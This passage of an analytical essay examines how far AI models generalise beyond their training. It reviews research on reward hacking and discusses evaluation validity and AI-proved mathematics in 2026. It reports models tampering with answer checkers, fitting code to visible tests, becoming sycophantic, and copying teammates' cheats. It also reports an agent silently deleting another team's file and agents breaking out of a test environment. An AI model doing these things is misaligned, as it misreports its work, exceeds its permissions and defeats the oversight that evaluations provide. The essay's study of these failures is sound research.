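
Here πᵢ(y | x) is the probability that policy i gives response y to prompt x, and the weight wᵢ is how often the model uses that policy. In the idealised version, RL changes only the weights. Let rᵢ be the average reward of policy i on the training tasks and r̄ the average for the whole mixture. The balance between two policies then changes at the rate

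d/dt ln(wᵢ / wⱼ) = wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄) − wⱼ(rⱼ − r̄)

Barzdukas and colleagues prove that a model eventually stops using any policy that earns less than the best reward. If two policies tie for the best reward r, one pulls ahead of the other at a rate of (wᵢ − wⱼ)(r − r̄), where w is how much the model uses each policy and r̄ is the average reward. The policy that the model used more at the start therefore gets further ahead. The formula includes only rewards from training tasks, so how a policy behaves on other tasks doesn't affect whether the model keeps using it.

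The experiment built a real mixture of two characters, Alice and Bob, using multiple-choice questions, each prefixed with "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Alice answers A questions correctly and refuses B questions, and Bob does the reverse. After SFT on 1,500 example answers written for the two characters, Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, answered as each about half the time. RL then used only A questions and rewarded correct answers, whatever name came with them.

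After RL on A questions, the model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions. RL on B questions had the opposite effect. Both labels came with the same questions, so the model still had the knowledge it needed for B. It had answered 65.1% correctly before any of this training, so RL on A mostly restored what it could already do. The pattern was the same in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and when two different sets of exam questions replaced the artificial labels.

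A second experiment imitated limited task coverage. It used six labels, A to F, and 20 policies, each of which answered questions with three of the labels and refused those with the other three. RL on questions labelled A, D and F selected the one policy that answered all three. Accuracy rose to about 60% on those labels and dropped to zero on B, C and E. Goddard and colleagues had found that wider training eventually gave a general solution, but training on half of the labels did not give one here.

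The last experiment used years as labels, to imitate a model that stays in use while the world changes. The Cutoff-2024 policy answered questions up to 2024 and refused later ones, and Cutoff-2025 and Cutoff-2026 did the same for their years. The SFT data was 80% Cutoff-2024, 15% Cutoff-2025 and 5% Cutoff-2026. RL on 2025 questions raised the share of Cutoff-2025 to 81%, and further RL on 2026 questions raised the share of Cutoff-2026 to 96%. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout. A developer who updated such a model every year with recent tasks would fix its failures on those tasks, but the model would fail in the same way on the following year's tasks.

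The first of those updates is also an example of a tie. Cutoff-2025 and Cutoff-2026 both answer 2025 questions correctly, so they received the same reward, although Cutoff-2026 would have been better for the developer. Cutoff-2025 won because the SFT data had given it a three-to-one lead.

The results depend heavily on what went into the mixture. No policy in it answered on every label or in every year, so whichever one won in training had to fail somewhere else. An ordinary model, such as the original Gemma, does have a policy of answering everything. If SFT had kept that policy in the mixture, the policy would have tied with the winner, and its starting share would have determined how the model behaved outside training. Barzdukas and colleagues call their models artificial and offer them as proof that such failures can happen, without estimating how often they do.

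### How a few cheating examples grow into a habit

The unwanted behaviour in those experiments was refusal, which earns no reward. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which the unwanted behaviour earns the full reward. The model has to combine a few numbers into an expression that equals a target. For example, it can make 22 from 3, 5 and 7 with 3 × 5 + 7. It can edit both the file containing the problem and the program that checks the answer. RL rewards the model when the check passes. The researchers also test whether the expression solves the original problem, but they don't use this result in the reward. An attempt is a hack if the check passes but the original problem is still unsolved.

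The researchers first applied RL to eight small open models. Two learned to cheat, and the other six improved at the arithmetic. The researchers then repeated the process with those six, but started with SFT on solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. They followed common practice and kept all 15,599 solutions that passed the check. But o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it could not find an answer, and those attempts also passed, making up about 1.2% of the data, or fewer than 200 examples.

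After SFT, the models still hardly ever cheated. After RL, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B cheated on more than 96% of the problems. Some models had been solving problems honestly before they switched to cheating. When the researchers removed the cheating examples and retrained Qwen2.5-7B with the same faulty check, hacking stayed close to zero and the model solved about 78% of the problems.

SFT on data that included cheating examples had less effect on some models. Llama 3.1-8B almost never cheated afterwards, and the smaller Llama 3.2-3B cheated less than 20% of the time. But Llama 3.2-3B cheated about 80% of the time when trained on a smaller set of 2,000 examples, 100 of which showed cheating. That set had fewer cheating examples than the large one but a higher proportion of them, so the proportion seems to matter more than the number.

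Khalifa and colleagues tested whether the habit carried over to programming problems from HumanEval. The models could see a few of the tests but not the rest, and another language model judged whether each solution was an attempt to cheat. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share of cheats rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Qwen2.5-7B had tampered with the check in the number game, but the cheating solutions on HumanEval fitted the code to the visible tests, so the model had not simply repeated a trick from training.

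A drop in honest solutions can't be the main reason these rates rose. The rates count only solutions that passed, so they would also rise if training had made honest solutions rarer. To produce the rise in Qwen2.5-7B, however, honest solutions would have had to become about 20 times rarer. The new problems did come in the same format as the number game, which may have prompted the habit.

### From code to flattery

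Learning to cheat on code can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated tasks. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to exploit the scoring of programming tasks, then tested whether it kept correct answers when users disagreed. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, rose from 36.2% to 58.7%, although the training had never rewarded it. Training on sycophancy also raised the rate of cheating on code, from 4.2% to 28.3%.

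This pressure was much stronger than a developer would normally apply by accident, because the model earned reward both for high scores and for evading a second network that was learning to detect cheating. Both comparisons used the model before this training as the baseline. Some of the rise in sycophancy could therefore have come from heavy code training making the model less sure of its other answers. A comparison with a model trained equally hard on honest code would settle this.

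*Countdown-Code* cites similar evidence from a larger developer. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that Claude models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks later cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety-related code in unrelated settings.

Bad habits can spread in a regular way. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five open models on bad answers in one field and measured how often they gave bad answers in others. If p is the rate in the field they trained on and q the rate in another field, the results lay close to a line of the form

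Φ⁻¹(q) = α + β · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, and α and β depend on the two fields. For unsafe medical advice and unsafe advice on home repairs, the same line fitted all the models with an R² of 0.97. For sycophancy, the two rates were about equal, so a model that learned to flatter people who asked legal questions flattered people with financial questions just as often.

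Useful skills carried over less fully when Mehta and colleagues trained a model on office work. Flattery probably carries over more fully because it needs no new ability. The models could already agree with a user or give careless advice, so fine-tuning only had to make them do it more often.

Frontier models can pick up cheating from the text in their context, without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which copies of six frontier models worked on problems and could see their teammates' submissions. Agents were then given a new problem with no submissions to copy. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Even 32% is high, perhaps because the agents had been told that any work passing the visible tests would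 be accepted.

### More cheating on harder tasks

Bhatia's 15-puzzle model could do nothing but write moves, so on an unfamiliar board it could only fail. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave frontier and open models the same puzzle and access to files in which they had planted shortcuts. A program recorded whether the model used a shortcut, so the measurement did not depend on judging the model's intentions.

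One study tested five models on the 15-puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi and the word game Wordle, each at five levels of difficulty. For most of the models and games, cheating became more common as the task became harder. With only ten runs per model at each level, individual results are uncertain, but the same trend in several models and games is unlikely to be due to chance.

The formula for mixtures offers one explanation. Suppose that a model cheats in a share c of its attempts and always gets the reward when it does, while its honest attempts succeed with probability s. Then ln(c / (1 − c)) grows in training at the rate

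2c(1 − c)(1 − s)

If honest work always succeeds, s is 1 and cheating doesn't increase. From the same starting share, cheating grows eight times as fast on tasks where honest work succeeds 20% of the time as on tasks where it succeeds 90% of the time. If the model never cheats, c is zero and stays there, as it nearly did in *Countdown-Code* after the researchers cleaned the SFT data. A model trained on a mixture of easy and hard tasks could therefore learn to cheat mainly on the hard ones. Roth and colleagues tested finished models, so their results are consistent with this account but can't confirm it.

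The models may not always have known that they were cheating. The ordinary instructions gave the rules of the game but didn't forbid opening other files, and a model might open one out of something like curiosity. When the instructions explicitly banned hacking, all five models cheated less, but none stopped completely. In a series of ten Wordle games, a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again, which is hard to explain as an accident.

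### Is hacking a sign of narrow ability?

When a model learns a habit in a number game and then shows it in programming, the habit has generalised. To cheat in a new setting, the model has to work out how that setting measures success and how to meet that measure, and Qwen2.5-7B did this by a different method from the one it had practised. Some hacks take more skill than the task itself. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for information about the cybersecurity test they were taking. This made the agents dangerous and their test results worthless, but systems that can do only what they have practised could hardly have done it.

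Kruer therefore can't count hacking as further evidence for his "small neighborhood". Hacking is evidence that models are unreliable, which is a serious fault in a product, but an unreliable system can have broad abilities. A sceptic could fairly reply that "satisfy whatever check is visible" is a very simple rule, which can spread widely even if difficult skills don't. So hacking is also poor evidence of broad skill, except in cases like the July break-in, where the hack itself was difficult.

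A hack can also hide a model's inability to do the task. The rise in cheating on harder puzzles suggests that models often cheat because they can't find an honest solution, as o4-mini did in the number game. Yet some of the models in *Countdown-Code* gave up honest methods that had been working. A researcher can tell the two cases apart by removing the shortcut and running the same task again to see whether the model can solve it honestly.

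Models also don't seem to have a single tendency to cheat that shows up everywhere, so a model that rarely takes one kind of shortcut may often take another. Roth and colleagues ran 12 models on 21 games with four kinds of shortcut. Grok 4.1 Fast looked up hidden solutions in 56.3% of its runs but never interfered with an opponent's instructions. GLM-5.1 looked up hidden solutions in only 10% of its runs but read its opponent's private instructions in 60%.

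### The same tasks, very different rates

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published results for 20 recent models in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. As Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the test, each model worked through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of every variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The measure is the share of runs with any cheating, averaged over the scenarios. These are some of the rates that Gray Swan and InternetUA give:

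| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

With at least 125 runs per model, chance can't explain differences of this size, but the rates do depend on the test. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, looked for cheating in cybersecurity tasks. It treats its rates as minimum estimates because its automatic monitor may miss cases. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on those tests, gives rates from 7.8% to 14.1% for five models, with GPT-5.4 the worst. But in Roth and colleagues' games, GPT-5.4 had the lowest average of all 12 models, at 8.5%. The Gray Swan figures are mainly useful for comparing models on the same scenarios, and a buyer should not expect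 the same percentages in other work.

### Can only expert specifications prevent it?

Kruer argues that rigorous specification by experts is the only solution to reward hacking. If a model exploits any gap between the measure and the purpose, someone who knows the field and writes specifications well has to close the gaps, and he thinks very few people can do both. The work is also expensive. By his account, a typical processor project has about three engineers who specify and check the design for every one who designs it. In many projects the specification also changes as people learn from building the product, so they can't write it once and leave the rest to a model.

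He considers pure mathematics the easiest case, because a theorem is already an exact specification and a proof checker can verify the result. Even there, models have exploited faults in the checker. For other work, he considers human review the best alternative, but people can't keep up with the models' output, and expert reviewers have let malicious code into widely used software.

Exact specifications can't be the only cure, because models given the same scenarios cheat at very different rates. In Gray Swan's tests, the rates ran from 0.8% to 62.8%, and Google's models alone ranged from 8.0% to 62.8%. Most of this difference must come from the models, and probably from how their developers trained them. According to 茄子, AISI similarly concluded that cheating depends largely on training techniques and not just on a model's capability. The low rates probably don't reflect a lack of skill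 at cheating, since GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most capable models available.

*Countdown-Code* supports this with an experiment in which the same faulty check led to almost universal cheating after one set of SFT data and almost none after another. Kruer could point out that the researchers needed exact knowledge of the right answers to clean the data. But they needed it only once, before training, whereas the specifications he has in mind often have to be revised as the work goes on. Khalifa and colleagues also tried reducing the reward whenever a program detected that the model had altered the files, which requires no knowledge of the right answer. This brought hacking below 20% while the model kept improving at the real task, and the strongest penalty cut cheating on HumanEval from 38% to 15%.

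Telling a model not to cheat works less well. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three versions of the instructions. Detailed rules and a warning of the consequences reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than before. When Khalifa and colleagues strictly banned hacking in the prompts during RL, the model hacked less but also stopped solving any problems honestly.

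The comparison between models has a weakness that follows from the work on mixtures. Barzdukas and colleagues point to extensive evidence that frontier models can tell artificial tests from real use. Training that punishes cheating in recognisable tests would favour honesty in tests alone as much as honesty everywhere, because both earn the same reward. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, which prevents developers from training on them but doesn't prevent models from recognising them as tests.

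Even if the 0.8% rate held in ordinary use, a firm that gave a model 10,000 tasks a day would get about 80 hacked results, and nothing would distinguish them from the rest. Kruer's point about cost therefore still applies wherever a single bad result is expensive, although he is wrong that only specification reduces hacking. A firm that makes prototypes can tolerate 80 bad results a day, but a chip designer would still have to pay for the specification and the checks.

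## When can results from small or fine-tuned models be extended to frontier systems?

Researchers can trace a failure to its cause most clearly in models whose entire training they control. Such models are usually small, heavily fine-tuned on one artificial task, or both. Kruer's argument depends on these models' weakness carrying over to frontier models, which are larger and learn from more varied data.

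König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, state the problem precisely. Let ψ stand for a training recipe, meaning all the choices that go into producing a model. A researcher wants to know what a change *a* to the recipe does to an outcome *y*, such as accuracy on a test. The effect is

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

where E is the average over the random variation in training and ∅ means no change. In the letter puzzles, *a* was leaving out every problem that rotates twice, and *y* was accuracy on those problems. Zhao and colleagues found a very large effect under their own recipe. A claim about frontier models concerns the effect under a different recipe, which outsiders can't afford to run.

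Results from small models sometimes predict those of large ones well. König and colleagues cite a team that forecast the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from models trained with a thousandth of the computation. But the most successful forecasts are of pretraining loss, which changes smoothly as models grow, and several groups found that these forecasts hold only while the mix of training data stays the same. Researchers can't use small models to study an ability that appears only above a certain size. They also can't establish from small experiments alone that the results carry over, so someone has to check at the larger scale.

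Five differences between the two kinds of model could matter:

| Difference | Models in the controlled experiments | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Mostly from thousands to a few billion parameters | Usually secret, but much larger |
| Breadth of training | Often one kind of puzzle | Text on almost every subject and many kinds of task |
| Language | Often letters, tile numbers or coordinates | Mostly ordinary language and code |
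| Room to revise | Often a fixed number of steps | Long working, in which a model can change its approach |
| Tools | Usually none | Programs, files and web searches |

### Size

The evidence on model size is mixed. Zhao and colleagues trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters. Larger models learned more quickly from added examples, but models of all sizes failed in the same way on problems beyond those examples. *COGITAO* (2025) reports no clear benefit from size on new combinations in visual puzzles, but its largest model in that comparison had only 25 million parameters.

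In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), larger networks were consistently better at combining relations they had learned. But networks of medium width did best at analogies, and the skill was harder to train into the widest ones. Deeper networks sometimes did worse too, possibly because the training settings, which were the same at every depth, didn't suit them.

Unsuitable settings are a particular danger in small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied how predictably the pretraining loss falls as models grow from 4 million to 268 million parameters. They saw no regular pattern when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size. A pattern appeared with 64 combinations and was accurate with 256. About 8% of combinations came close to the best result in the smallest model, compared with 28% in a model with 134 million parameters.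 A researcher who tries only a few combinations could therefore mistake the effect of unsuitable settings for a limit of small models. This probably doesn't explain the letter-puzzle failures, because those models were perfect on familiar problems. But the settings could still have affected which of two equally successful rules a model learned.

The way a model receives new material may matter more than its size. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes experiments by Qiu and colleagues, who asked language models to translate sentences into formal commands that combined familiar parts in new ways. When they fine-tuned the models, larger ones generally did no better than smaller ones, and sometimes worse. When they put examples in the prompt, larger models did better, although smaller fine-tuned models still beat them. A fine-tuning experiment that finds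 no benefit from size therefore doesn't show that size is useless in general.

### Breadth of training

The claim that broader training improves generalisation has stronger support. Goddard and colleagues found that small transformers switched to a general solution once their training tasks were varied enough. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that, in a related case, a transformer trained on diverse tasks makes almost no error on a task that had zero probability in training. The proof covers only changes in the hidden task, with inputs drawn from the same distribution as in training.

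In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) tested the effects of data variety and quantity separately in image models. More variety helped the models handle new combinations of familiar features, but more data of the same kind did not. DINO and CLIP, two widely used models with broad pretraining, did better than chance on such combinations but were far from perfect.

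A small study that stops training early could wrongly conclude that varied pretraining is a disadvantage. In *Facts in Stats* (2025), models with more varied pretraining began with lower accuracy but later overtook the others, while those with very little variety mostly failed to recover however long they were trained.

The measured benefit of training on more tasks is smaller for reinforcement learning. *Forge* (2026) compares training on three kinds of optimisation problem with training on ten, using about the same amount of data in total. The average score on other kinds of test was 53.0 with three and 53.6 with ten. The 0.6-point gap could easily be chance, but spreading the data over more tasks did not lower the average score.

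The failures of LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B on the letter puzzles are the hardest results for this view to explain, because both models had broad pretraining. But their fine-tuning was long and used a single template. König and colleagues warn against using fine-tuning to find out what a model would have learned from the same data in pretraining. In privacy research, this method exaggerates how much private text a model would reveal, because models often forget a text they saw once, early in pretraining, but memorise it when repeatedly fine-tuned on it.

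A model trained on letter puzzles alongside thousands of other tasks might learn them less rigidly. An experimenter could test this by mixing the puzzles into broad training instead of adding them at the end.

### Language and room to revise

In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke argues that the letter puzzles leave out most of what makes reasoning models work. He says reasoning means choosing between approaches, which models do in ordinary language, with phrases such as "wait, what if we tried". He considers rotating and shifting letters only computation, because the model follows a set procedure and has no chance to notice a mistake and turn back. He also objects that a model with about 600,000 parameters is too small to reason at all, and that the study never compares models with people.

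Zhao and colleagues found the same failures in models of up to 14 billion parameters, which answers part of the objection about size. Goedecke takes it as known that reasoning appears only in larger models, without giving a threshold. But Zhao and colleagues trained the larger models on the same fixed steps, so those models had no more room to revise than the small ones.

Room to revise helps models avoid some errors but not others. In the running-total tests of Sinha and colleagues, reasoning before each answer stopped earlier errors from causing new ones. Reasoning also lets a model try several approaches to a difficult problem. But more reasoning did not help o3 count unfamiliar kinds of item. Revision should help most when a model has made a slip. If it has learned a wrong rule, it may check its work with the same rule and miss the error.

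The effect of natural language is less certain, and it could help or hinder generalisation. A model trained on English has already learned what "rotate it again" means, while the models trained on letter strings had only examples to learn from. But familiar words also bring associations, and the wording of famous puzzles misled models that could solve the same problem in another form. Zhao and colleagues accept that their strings lack the richness of language, and suspect failures in real use are harder to notice. A direct test would leave out the same combination of steps from two sets of training data, one written in sentences and the other in arbitrary symbols.

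### Tools

Tools have a clearer effect. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) trained models inside a harness, the program that controls what text a model receives and what actions it can take. Their main harness keeps a long document outside the model's context. The model writes code to inspect parts of the document and can pass pieces to new copies of itself.

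Researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with RL on short tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. Without a harness, the model often earned a higher reward in training than it did with one, but it struggled with the longer tasks. With the harness, its results on long tasks closely followed its results on short ones. Some of the texts were too long for the model's normal context window, which the researchers had to extend for the version without a harness, so part of that version's failure may have come from length alone.

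Other tests changed the subject matter instead. In one, the model trained on finding texts written in a similar style and then had to find similar mathematics problems, searching 300 documents in both cases. The harness again gave the best transfer.

Zhang and colleagues explain this by saying that an unfamiliar task can consist of familiar parts. For example, finding the most common complaint in 10,000 emails is a new task for a model, and it may lose track if it reads them all at once. But a program can give each email to a fresh copy of the model, which then has only a routine task to do, and count the answers.

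Kruer's "small neighborhood" could therefore fairly describe each call to a model and still underestimate what the whole system can do. But the system needs a good way to divide the work, and Zhang and colleagues tested only tasks that could be divided in much the same way as the training tasks. They share some of Kruer's concern, calling the generalisation of frontier models limited and poorly understood, and warning that unless systems can combine what they learn, "every new domain will demand its own training data".

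### From a toy failure to an "illusion"

Zhao and colleagues called a model's reasoning a mirage based on tests with letter strings, and Shojaee and colleagues inferred "fundamental barriers" from four puzzles. A June 2025 reply to the puzzle study traced this form of argument back about sixty years. In it, a critic grants that neural networks do impressive things, shows that they fail at a toy task or in a simplified theory, and concludes that the impressive results are an illusion produced by memorised examples and shortcuts.

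The oldest example is from the late 1960s, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a network with a single layer can't compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The theorem still holds for single-layer networks, but it was misleading about networks with more layers, which can compute "exclusive or".

A history of mistaken predictions doesn't refute a new one, especially when a defender of neural networks has chosen the examples. The more useful part of the reply is a set of three demands on anyone who claims a fundamental limit:

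- a proof that applies to real models, or a strong trend in the evidence, instead of a few toy examples;
- an account of what models already do well, such as writing software, and of why the limit matters despite it;
- a reason to think that the limit will survive further progress and deliberate attempts to remove it.

The letter-puzzle study doesn't meet the conditions for extending its results to frontier systems. Its theorem is false as stated for trained models. The study attributes successes to similarity with the training data, which outsiders can't measure for a frontier model. Adding a few examples also fixed the failure.

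These demands are too strict for a claim about what models do now, though they are reasonable for a claim about what models can never do. For example, a hospital that wants to know whether a model will misread today's prescriptions doesn't need proof that next year's model will too.

### Can success be better evidence than failure?

Sceptics can reply that, without test data known to have been held out of training, the claim that large models generalise is as hard to test as the claim that they don't. Zhao and colleagues note that the training data of commercial models is secret, so researchers can't measure how far a test question lies from it.

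Some sceptics also argue that benchmark scores are weaker evidence than adversarial tests, which are designed to defeat shortcuts. Benchmark questions leak into training data, developers optimise for well-known tests, and few benchmarks come with evidence that a high score predicts good performance on other tasks. A model may also answer a question correctly without the understanding a person would need. In one science test, GPT-4 correctly answered 65% of physics questions from a fixed public list but 26% of newly generated ones, though the new questions may also have been harder.

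This is a good argument about individual results. If a model changes its answer when someone adds an irrelevant fact, it was not relying only on the facts that matter, whereas a high score can't rule out a shortcut. But adversarial tests, like any collection of striking failures, can't show how often models fail in ordinary use. Much of the evidence sceptics used to make this case in 2025 also came from older models such as BERT and GPT-4, and researchers had had little time to test the first reasoning models.

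### Does one test of generalisation predict another?

Both sides tend to treat a result on one unfamiliar test as a sign of how a model will do on others. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, examined this assumption using natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned models from two open families, OPT and OLMo2, on up to 128 examples from one collection of sentence pairs, then tested them on seven other collections.

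These are the average scores of the largest models after fine-tuning on 128 examples from SNLI. Guessing would score 50%.

| Test | OPT, 30 billion parameters | OLMo2, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (same collection as training) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI | 52.0% | 73.9% |
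| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

A researcher who used only MNLI would conclude that OPT generalises well, and one who used only PAWS would conclude that it doesn't generalise at all. SciTail and WNLI would lead to opposite conclusions about which model is better.

Scores on different tests often rise together simply because a model is getting better at the task. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues saved each model at several points during fine-tuning. For each test *d*, they estimated the score that a model would normally get, given its score on the training collection, and subtracted this from its actual score:

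e_d = (actual score on d) − (score expected from performance on the training collection)

If a saved model would normally score 60% on a test but scores 65%, then e_d is 5 points. The correlation between these differences was then calculated for each pair of tests. A positive correlation means that a model that does unexpectedly well on one test tends to do so on the other.

They found no general pattern. Some pairs correlated positively and others negatively, and the same pair could correlate positively in one model and negatively in another. The correlations were not stronger in larger models. Boglioni and colleagues reached the same conclusion in the version published in July 2026, which adds a third model family, SmolLM.

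The method may make the tests look less related than they are. OPT scored close to chance on several of them, and variation around 50% is mostly noise, so it can't correlate strongly with scores on other tests. The method also compares versions of one model within a training run, so it doesn't measure whether a model that beats another on one unfamiliar test will usually beat it on the next. In the raw scores, the largest models led on most tests.

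Even so, a single shifted test is a poor basis for judging how well a model generalises, whether a sceptic is relying on the Tower of Hanoi or an optimist on SWE-Bench Pro. All the models studied had at most 32 billion parameters and did one kind of task, so the findings don't establish whether frontier models' results are equally inconsistent.

### Performance and competence

A wrong answer can mean that a model lacks an ability, or that something prevented it from using the ability. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) separates these cases with a distinction from linguistics and psychology between competence, which is a system's underlying knowledge or capacity, and performance, which is what it does. In experiments, for example, infants stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface, as if surprised, which suggests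 they know that unsupported things fall. They still drop their toys, probably because they can't yet control their hands.

Language models can do worse on a test because of how it asks for the answer. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe grammar tests that asked a model which of two sentences was better English. Researchers often got better results by checking which sentence the model assigned a higher probability, so the question itself had added a difficulty. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model that can't answer in the required format when asked about someone's false belief may still assign a higher probability to the right ending.

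Too little computation can also hide an ability, as when a model must answer without first writing out intermediate steps. Interference from another process can have the same effect. Millière and Rathkopf cite a small transformer that had learned a general method for a kind of addition but still made mistakes on new sums until it lost the answers it had memorised earlier.

Goedecke's third point is that comparisons with people need the same care. He argues that people also use rules of thumb, get distracted by irrelevant details and reason badly outside their own field. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for judging machines against an inflated idea of human ability. Millière and Rathkopf describe a case in which people beat language models at sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions and practice.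 With a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

One of Firestone's rules for a fair comparison is to give people the same limitations as the machine. For the letter puzzles, this would mean showing people strings and unexplained symbols, with one combination missing, and never telling them that the symbols are instructions. Under those conditions, some people might learn the wrong rule too.

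The distinction also applies to successes, since a model can succeed at a task without having the ability it is meant to test. A student can pass an exam by cheating, and a program can answer addition questions by looking up the sums in a large enough table. The letter models that gave right answers after wrong steps are similar, as are the models that passed programming tests by cheating. Millière and Rathkopf say that researchers often use the distinction to doubt a language model's successes but rarely to question its failures.

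Used carelessly, the argument that some obstacle hid a model's ability could excuse any failure. Researchers can guard against this by naming the suspected obstacle, removing it and testing again. Because a chimpanzee's throat may be unsuited to speech, psychologists taught a chimpanzee called Nim sign language. He still didn't learn grammar, which made it more likely that he lacked the capacity. Firestone gives a similar case in machines. Nine image-recognition networks could learn whether one shape was inside another, but they stayed near chance at telling whether two shapes were the same. Limits on their visual input or answer options could not explain the failure.

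By this standard, o3's difficulty with counting is more than a problem with how the task is presented, because the obvious remedies did not fix it. On the Tower of Hanoi, models can find a solution and write it as a program, but they cannot carry out a very long one unaided.

### Sometimes, usually or never

The controlled results support the claim that frontier models *sometimes* fail outside their training distribution, because they show how ordinary training can produce such failures when the data fit a simple wrong rule as well as the right one. Frontier models are not immune to this. Proving that they do fail requires testing them directly, but the controlled results help explain those failures.

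Results from small or fine-tuned models can't show that frontier models *usually* fail on unfamiliar tasks. Zhao and colleagues chose which combination to leave out of training, so the model's near-zero accuracy reflects a gap they created deliberately. That accuracy doesn't measure how many such gaps remain in a frontier model's training, or how often users' requests fall into them.

The claim that the current method cannot produce broad competence is also unsupported. Experiments by Goddard and colleagues disprove its most sweeping version, that transformers can never generalise beyond their training distribution, but they don't show that any lab's training is varied enough for legal drafting or accountancy.

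Fine-tuning a capable model heavily on a narrow set of examples, as Zhao and colleagues did with Qwen3-14B, makes it resemble a small model, so results from small models are most likely to apply in this case. A company that fine-tunes a frontier model on invoices with exactly two tax rates should therefore test it on invoices with one.

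## Can training coverage explain what frontier models have achieved?

Controlled experiments show how training can leave a model with narrow abilities, but they can't show how much of a frontier model's success comes from practice on similar tasks. Frontier models' achievements are better evidence of that, especially in mathematics, where AI solved several famous open problems in 2026.

### What AI proved in 2026

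The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow. For a fluid that keeps the same density, they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = ν∇²u − ∇p + f,  with ∇ · u = 0

where u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f an outside force such as gravity. For roughly 90 years, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), mathematicians could not tell whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. In such a "blow-up", the speed becomes infinite at some point after a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for the answer, as it does for each of its Millennium Prize Problems.

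On 8 September, OpenAI published a proof that a blow-up can happen. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, about 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model found the proof in 88 hours. Another model then took 17 hours to write it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

The proof needs a force f that is smooth but highly contrived. According to Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, most experts had wanted to know what happens without any force, and three mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method could never be used to settle that question. Ten weeks later, on 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof, made with heavy use of AI, that the equations can blow up with f = 0. *Unforced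 Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) lists it with two other results from the same day: a similar proof for fluids without friction (ν = 0), and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

where s is a complex number, which has a real and an imaginary part. The sum has a finite value only if the real part is above 1, but mathematicians have a standard way of extending the function to other values of s. Bernhard Riemann proposed that, apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, ζ(s) equals zero only where the real part of s is exactly ½. This limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis guarantees that a standard formula gets that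 number right to within about 1.1 million.

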